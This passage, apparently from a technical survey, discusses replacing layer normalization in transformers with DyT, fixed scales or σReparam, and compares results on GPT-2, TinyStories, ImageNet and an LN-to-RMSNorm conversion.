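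DyT still protects against rare inputs at inference. Each output of a DyT layer is at most $|\gamma_i|+|\beta_i|$ in absolute value, so a final DyT layer bounds the loss, as a final LN does. A fixed scale doesn't, as the breakdown of the LN-free GPT-2 XL showed. No layer can have both DyT's bounded output and a fixed scale's exact additivity, because a non-constant affine map is unbounded.

### Can a model have both stable training and an affine form?

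The best evidence that language models can work without normalization comes from models that used it early and had it removed later. This has worked in GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, by fine-tuning, and in TinyStories models of up to 30 million, during the original training. DyT has been used to train a 70-billion-parameter model, but it leaves a nonlinear step at inference, as *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* points out.

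In vision models, σReparam has roughly matched LN's accuracy without leaving a nonlinearity in its place. It controls the size of the weight matrices during training instead of the size of the activations, and afterwards the weights are ordinary constants. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, it scored 82.5% and 83.0% on ImageNet at two model sizes, compared with 82.3% and 83.1% for LN. They did not include it in their language-model tests. Training a language model this way would be a natural alternative to removing LN by fine-tuning.

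A pretrained model could also be converted to DyT or Derf, but published attempts are hard to find. In the nearest example, *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) replaced LN with RMSNorm while converting a model called Orion to the Llama architecture, copying the LN gains and discarding the biases. The KL divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones, was 4.03 after the swap. Training only the normalization weights for 100 steps reduced it to 0.27. Starting from random normalization weights, it fell only from 38.7 to 35.3, so inheriting the old gains was essential. This change is much easier than removing LN, though, because RMSNorm still divides every token by its own scale.

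A fixed scale is also a limiting case of DyT, because

$$\frac{\tanh(\alpha x)}{\alpha}\;\to\;x\qquad\text{as }\alpha\to0.$$

One could therefore train a model with DyT, then slowly lower $\alpha$ while dividing the tanh's output by $\alpha$ to preserve the size of ordinary values, until the tanh is close enough to linear to fold into the neighbouring weights. One could also do the reverse and add a weak tanh, $\tanh(\alpha x)/\alpha$, to an LN-free model. With $\alpha=0.01$, an input of 5 becomes 4.996, while an input of 500 becomes 100. Adding this function before the fixed scales in GPT-2 XL would barely change how the model processes ordinary text and might stop the runaway growth, but the model would no longer be exactly affine at those points. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.
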